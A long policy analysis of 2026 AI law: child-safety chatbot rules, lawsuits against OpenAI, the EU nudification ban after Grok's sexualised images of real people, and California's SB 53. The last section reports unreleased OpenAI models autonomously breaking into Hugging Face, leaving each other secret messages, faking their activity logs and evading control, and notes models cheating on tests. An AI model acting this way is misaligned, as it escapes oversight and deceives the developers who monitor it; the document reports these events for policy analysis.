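Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

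The attorney general can clarify some of this with regulations, and is unlikely to sue over one kind remark about an essay. Vague wording is also harder to evade than a precise list of forbidden phrases. But companies had only 65 days between the law's signing and its start date, and a careful company won't rely on a prosecutor's restraint when each violation could cost $25,000. Some companies will probably bar minors. The bill's sponsor accepted that outcome, saying that companies that can't make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children.

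The free speech objection is that both states restrict chatbot speech based on its content. California's election deepfake law had the same problem, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on selling violent video games to minors. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, as Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

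The states can reply that they are regulating the design of a product that companies sell to children. Judge Conway made a similar distinction between an app's design and the ideas its characters express. By that distinction, rules on notifications and memory should be easier to defend than New York's ban on opinions, which restricts what a chatbot says. The parts about encouraging suicide also have a much stronger justification than the parts about flattery. If a court strikes down one provision of either law, the rest stays in effect.

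Age checks affect adults too, because a company cannot identify the children without checking everyone. Adults may have to give up some privacy before discussing a medical or legal problem. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or preserves the user's anonymity, and to delete the information immediately after the check. Companies may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. California uses age brackets from phones and app stores, so people don't have to prove their age to every chatbot, but this fails if a child borrows a parent's phone.

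In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. But states already had the power to keep such material from children, so the decision is only a partial precedent for requiring age checks before a chatbot gives an opinion on an essay.

### The state lawsuits and federal inaction

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately in eight state courts, but that the complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. Florida had sued in June. All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Demands to regulate chatbots are therefore not confined to Democratic states such as California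 and New York.

The states rely mainly on existing consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of telling parents that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Consumer protection laws generally cover both products and services, so the states may not have to establish which one ChatGPT is, the main question in the families' cases in San Francisco. However, a company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less.

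The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands go far beyond child safety. They ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless those models can be shown to share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and models suited to users' ages, and says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

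A federal law could provide that, but Congress has not passed one. Senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors in October 2025, and a year later Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots in September 2025, but this inquiry created no new duties. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but when his executive order of December 2025 proposed a federal law to override state rules, it exempted child safety laws.

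## Grok's sexual images and the European ban on nudification systems

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X told the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women. Grok posted the results in public, showing people in bikinis, in underwear or in sexual poses. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on nudification systems, which are AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of a real person without consent. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never produce a forbidden output, a difficulty also raised by AB 1064, the chatbot bill that California's governor vetoed. The EU ban deals with this by exempting systems that have adequate safeguards. It also leaves out most pictures of people in bikinis, which seem to have been a large part of what Grok posted.

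### How many images Grok made

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and at the time also owned X, where Grok has its own account. Any user could ask that account to alter a photo, and the result appeared publicly on X. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

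Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January before the wave ended, used a separate collection.

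| | The Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including in underwear or swimwear | People in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | |

The CCDH's total is higher partly because it included men and children and covered 11 days instead of nine. Its sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the CCDH extrapolated from the sample to all 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period.

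The often-quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is an estimate based on 101 such images in the same sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the CCDH judged every picture correctly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the figure a minimum and describes all the images as child sexual abuse material. That description goes too far, because the legal definitions of such material are narrower than the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image.

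None of the three methods could establish whether the person in a picture had consented, so nobody knows how many of the images were non-consensual, but the number was clearly very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

### What X changed and how governments responded

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X stopped everyone from using the account to put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most such requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. After the change, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized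 images* reported that the app still undressed real people.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Both later lifted the blocks. The United States government did little at first. On 19 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described its intervention as limited.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have a site blocked. The data protection regulator began its own inquiry into X and xAI on 3 February.

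The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that these risks "seem to have materialised".

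Neither investigation had led to a finding or a fine over Grok by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content and set aside the duties that protect children from harmful material. Ofcom had discovered that pornography on X was sometimes visible from accounts without an age check. X fixed the fault, which was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

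Some victims have gone to court. The British MP Jess Asato, who criticised Grok in January, is suing xAI over fake sexual images of her, including one that depicts her as the victim of a sexual assault. According to Mladina's *EU prepovedala »aplikacije za slačenje«* (2026), she wants the court to order xAI to prevent such images.

### Why existing law did not settle the matter

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through a search, so it applied to the pictures on X. Its duties on illegal content did not apply if someone made the same picture in Grok's own app and kept it there. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, only for failing to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom had already fined a nudification site on similar grounds, according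 to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. The fine was for lacking robust age checks, which protect underage visitors rather than the people in the pictures.

The DSA has a similar gap. Its strongest duty, to look for and reduce "systemic risks", applies only to very large platforms and search engines. X is one of them, but it did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. Vergnolle argues that X should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system. In one of the reports, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

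Smaller sites have to act on illegal content only after someone reports it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found 50, including one in six of the female MEPs. Some of the 50 appeared only in leftover search results. The researchers found manipulated images still online for eight MEPs, all women. For 22, they found a page with a link to a nudification app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

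Shultz and colleagues point out that data protection law already prohibits making a fake sexual image of an identifiable person. But the law relies largely on victims to complain, and a victim may not know that the image exists. The operators of these sites are often anonymous or outside the EU. Someone who wants search results deleted has to ask for each page separately.

Criminal law was also incomplete. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make and publicly share sexual deepfakes without consent, but gives them until June 2027 to pass the necessary laws. It also does not ban the software used to make the images.

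### How the ban got into the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 did not ban nudification systems, although such apps were already common. Fake nude pictures of Spanish girls had caused an outcry in 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated. Early in 2026, a group of MEPs proposed a ban. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) traces the ban to this proposal but attributes the largest wave of public attention to Grok.

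The MEPs could also add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The Commission's proposal did not include a nudification ban. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the Omnibus through Parliament, led the push to add one, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

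Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the ban in May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the member states' representatives confirmed the text on 13 May. The two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

The law was signed about six months after the Grok images peaked, while the original AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's draft to its entry into force. Two things helped: a bill was already moving through Parliament, and its supporters wanted it finished before some of the old deadlines arrived in August. Few politicians would have wanted to defend nudification apps either. Without Grok, the MEPs might still have proposed the ban, but it probably would not have passed so quickly.

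### What the ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU considers too harmful to allow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, adds two:

- AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent.
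- AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an EU directive of 2011 defines it. Consent plays no part here. There is an exception for people who have a legal right to handle such material, such as police investigators and some testers of AI systems.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular image. Someone who posts a beach photo has not agreed to a nude version of it. Intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or people nobody could identify. It also allows edits that don't make an existing intimate picture more revealing, such as a new background.

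The ban does not cover a realistic picture that reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual activity, even if the person never agreed to it. It therefore leaves out the thousands of ordinary bikini pictures that Grok made, although very small bikinis and some of the poses could still count. The 2011 definition of child sexual abuse material also requires sexual conduct or a depiction of sexual organs, so it may not cover a picture of a child in a swimsuit. A wider ban would have covered clothing shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually, an example the drafters had in mind. The drafters could perhaps have required consent for swimwear pictures too.

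The rules differ for developers and deployers. A developer may not put a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. If the system has another purpose, it is still illegal if two conditions are both met:

1. The prohibited output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", and a user can get it without significantly modifying the system.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that the developer sees or hears about.

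A deployer breaks the ban only by deliberately using a system to make such material. The AI Act also imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a classmate therefore probably does not violate the ban, leaving the case to national criminal law.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses whichever is lower. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, and an order to leave the market would hurt it far more.

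### Three systems under the new text

A dedicated nudification app of the kind Köver describes lets a visitor sign up with an email address, get a few free pictures, and turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude. Because the app's purpose is to make such pictures, it is illegal unless it can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. A box in which the user claims to have permission would hardly be enough, because the user may not be the person in the photo. An app that verified people's identities and made nude images only of its own adult customers could probably stay on the market.

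A general image generator is harder to judge. It might refuse requests for nude pictures of real people, scan each finished image and suspend users who keep trying. The developer can foresee that some users will try to trick it, so its legality depends on how good these safeguards are. One successful trick does not make the system illegal, but if the same rewording works every time, the output is reproducible and the developer has to correct the fault after learning of it. This could matter for large companies too, since Köver notes that users can get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google.

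Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private in late January 2026. If they also produced realistic nudes of real people on request, the same service would now be illegal under the European ban on nudification systems. The ban does not apply to what Grok did before 2 December.

The last example is an open model, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a developer releases one with safeguards, and someone else retrains it to remove them and puts the result on a website. That person has made a new system and is responsible for it. The original developer is probably not responsible, because retraining is a significant technical modification and nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers. The regulation accounts for this by making the duty to correct misuse depend on how the developer released the system.

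A developer who released an open model today with safeguards that are easy to remove might be liable. Users of the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, could switch off its nudity filter with a small change to the code, which hardly seems a "significant technical modification". The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making open developers liable for every possible misuse would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies. Developers can reduce the risk before release, for example by removing sexual images from the training data so that the model never learns to make them.

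### Safeguards, missing authorities and foreign websites

The regulation sets no numerical threshold or test for an adequate safeguard. Its preamble lists examples, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering images and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The article is stricter and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" that output. Courts can use a preamble to interpret an article but not to override it, so developers cannot be sure how much failure the law permits.

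At Grok's scale, even a very good filter would fail often. The CCDH's estimate works out to about 270,000 sexualised images a day. If users made that many forbidden requests and the filter blocked 99.9% of them, it would still let through 270 a day. A regulator could reasonably consider that filter excellent because of its success rate, or inadequate because of the people it failed to protect.

The drafters had good reason to leave the standard open, since a fixed list of safeguards would soon be outdated, and a company could install everything on it while knowing that users had found a way around the safeguards. Unlike AB 1064, the EU's standard at least lets a developer defend itself with test results. Official guidance on what those tests should involve would help developers without changing the law.

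Another complaint is that some countries were not ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 MEPs had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which still lacked a proper enforcement framework a week before the ban began. Germany assigned enforcement to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new positions for its AI work.

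This matters less for Grok than for a small app. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office power to supervise AI built into very large platforms, and AI products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Grok fits both descriptions. But the Commission is supposed to look first at a platform's risk assessment under the DSA, and X's assessment did not mention Grok. The preamble also says officials may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials may therefore have to ask X again for evidence they already have.

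Many nudification sites are outside the EU. The ban applies to them if they offer their systems to people in the EU, but fines may be hard to collect. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) describes the same problem in Britain, where it can be particularly hard to get money from foreign sites that have no assets in the country. He suggests letting courts block a site or cut off its payments solely because it has not paid a fine, and making blocking orders extend automatically to copies of the site.

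Regulators can pressure the companies that these sites depend on. According to Mladina, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 nudification apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's during 2026, with more than 705 million downloads in total. Apple and Google have a lot to lose in Europe, and they can remove an app from their stores without finding its maker. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. They also want search engines to delete every result for a site that the authorities have seized. Nearly four months after authorities seized one such site, CFAKE, Google searches for ten MEPs still returned results from it.

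Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when the Commission had not finished enforcing the DSA against X. The objection is a good one for Grok, because X already had a duty in January to manage the risks of its service, and that duty can cover degrading bikini pictures that the new ban leaves out. The ban is more useful against the small apps, because the DSA's risk duties don't apply to them and a regulator can now act before a victim complains.

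### British and American laws on users and platforms

British law mostly targets the person who misuses the system. When the Grok images appeared, it was already a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Creating or requesting such an image also became a crime on 6 February 2026, when the government brought into force an offence that Parliament had passed in 2025. The law treats an image of someone in only their underwear as intimate, so it covers some pictures that the EU ban permits. It is less clear whether the law covers pictures of people in bikinis.

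The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal requirement did not yet apply when Grok's sexual images were spreading. Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, according to Shultz and colleagues, but the EU has set no fixed deadline.

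| | EU ban | British offences | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developer of the system | Person who creates, requests or shares the image | Person who publishes it, and the platform |
| Earliest point at which it applies | When the system goes on the market | When someone asks for the image | When someone publishes the image |
| Who has to act first | Regulator | Police | Police or the victim |
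| Main gap | Images already online | Anonymous or foreign users | Images that nobody has published |

A law against users puts the blame on the people who chose to humiliate someone, and it can apply whatever software they used. But the police can't investigate millions of requests, many from people in other countries. In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of making sexual deepfakes with Grok, though suing one user does little about a feature that is open to everyone.

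The removal duty helps victims get a picture taken down, which the EU ban does not address. But victims have to find the picture first, and it can spread widely on a social network in 48 hours. They may need to make another request for each copy. The duty also does not help when someone makes a picture in a private app and shows it to classmates on a phone.

Britain has tried to close some of these gaps through rules for platforms. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. The government also plans to ban nudification tools, but in January Burton reported doubts about whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok (*UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*). In the United States, Minnesota also wants to ban nudification apps, and xAI is suing the state over it.

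## The Hugging Face break-in and California's frontier AI law

The European ban on nudification systems applies once a developer puts a system on the market. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was still testing got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), already law by then, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but officials said OpenAI did not have to report this one. California lawmakers had to guess what kind of harm SB 53 should address, whereas lawmakers in the other cases mostly knew.

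The models were in an internal test and had not been publicly released. Neither Adam's Law nor the nudification ban puts duties on a developer whose model has no users yet, but the test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that were not yet public. They expect AI companies to keep using their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters for this test to measure how well the models could hack. A rule that applies only from release therefore does not cover a period when a model may be both new and unusually unrestricted.

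### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is the second attempt at a frontier AI law by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and have a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

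Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people "a false sense of security".

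Newsom also convened a group of researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but would have to disclose enough for others to check them. Wiener wrote SB 53 along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The bill dropped the audits and the kill switch, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as narrower than its predecessor.

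The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so SB 53 partly covers models before release.

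The "verify" half of the approach was weaker from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies complied, and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying.

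### What a developer has to report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California joined them with SB 53. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

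A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" in four parts, and an incident needs to meet only one of them. The second part depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the number of deaths at 100. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack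 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights and no known injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | An autonomous cyberattack, but with limited damage | No |
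| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Some signs of deception; the increase in risk is disputed | Unclear |

The weights in the first row are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The incident fell short of the second row only in scale. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, both of which are on the law's list. But even $10 million of damage would have been 1% of the required $1 billion.

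The deception clause is the hardest to interpret. Its exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading. The law also requires the reporting form to include a question about internal use, which implies that some reports will cover such use.

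When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an investigation. Mission Local reported that the investigation found the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear case of deceiving a developer's monitoring.

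The remaining question is whether the break-in demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It did in the sense that SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from control as routes to catastrophe, and the models had just shown they were capable of both. But almost any more capable model increases the risk somewhat, and a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than fifty deaths. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy and conclude that the law arguably did not apply.

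The state reached its view before METR and Redwood published. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". In the published account, he did not go through the four parts, so his reasons for rejecting the deception clause are unknown. The office later said the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Its conclusion is defensible, but the evidence about the faked logs makes it less obvious than it seemed in August.

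The clause is also somewhat circular. A developer has to know that a model was deceptive, and how much danger this revealed, before it knows whether it must report. Finding out such things is a large part of what incident reports are for. New York and Illinois have copied the definition, so they have the same problem. New York has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but it doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

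### What a report would have added

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. If the break-in had been reportable, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by 5 August. The report would have contained the incident's date, why it qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public would eventually have seen only anonymised totals, which would have revealed less than OpenAI's own announcement did.

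The Hugging Face break-in does not show that voluntary disclosure works well enough. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had said anything, so the incident would have become public anyway. Another incident was not certain to become public. According to Mission Local, Reuters reported in September that autonomous agents from OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. SB 53 covered none of these incidents either.

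Outside investigators also depend on the company's permission. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Both groups agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. A company that discloses voluntarily may also attract more scrutiny than one that stays silent, which could discourage disclosure.

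A broader definition would need a limit. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every deception would produce more reports than a small state office could handle. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on what an incident reveals, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission. That would have covered Hugging Face, the German website and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but not a model that only cheats inside its own test.

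Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying that it was designed to be updated. The law requires the state's technology department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. It doesn't require the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

### The European duty to report

The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. They must report to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

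A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following, according to the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025):

- death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlike California's definition, this one sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, and note that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The list offers at least two possible grounds for reporting it. An attack on a company's servers might be serious harm to property, and it might breach data protection rules if the models reached personal data. In July it was still unclear whether the models had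 taken any data belonging to customers or partners.

Bastians and Herbosch also warn that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. The wording of the Act suggests two possible reasons. First, the definition requires harm, so it might not cover a model that escapes from a test but is caught before it damages anything. Second, the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the break-in together with a more capable, unreleased model. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it had no duty to report. Europe's definition is broader than California's, but it may be less suited to unreleased models.

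The European penalties are much heavier. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine for failing to report incidents with high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets the same maximum for general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

### OpenAI's request and Newsom's order

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

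Monitoring would help where a better definition can't, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But it costs money, and OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said such rules could form a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had told Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs but young firms often can't. This objection is much weaker if the new duties apply only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, since a company of that size can presumably afford to monitor its own tests.

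Newsom acted on 18 September. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, after consulting national experts. The agency had to consider at least four:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers,
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file,
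- requiring a kill switch, with regular checks that it works, and
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

The last item is an unusually open example of writing a rule around an incident, since officials were to start from known events and draft wording that covered them. The order instructs state agencies and does not bind any company. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

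Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The agency's report appeared on 18 November, and Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more incidents and have a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

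The report also proposes giving officials the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Officials could decide later whether to impose a cap and how strict to make it, so this part of the proposal is more flexible than a ban, which is how Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI described it.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session of the legislature or using his existing powers.

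Newsom had already signed Senate Bill 813 in September, which lets the state certify independent verifiers to examine AI models for safety risks and recommend improvements. Using one appears to be voluntary for developers, since the order included a separate question about making it compulsory. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the application procedure, so a duty to host certified verifiers could hardly begin before then. The registry of AI auditors created by AB 1405 has a deadline of 1 December 2027.

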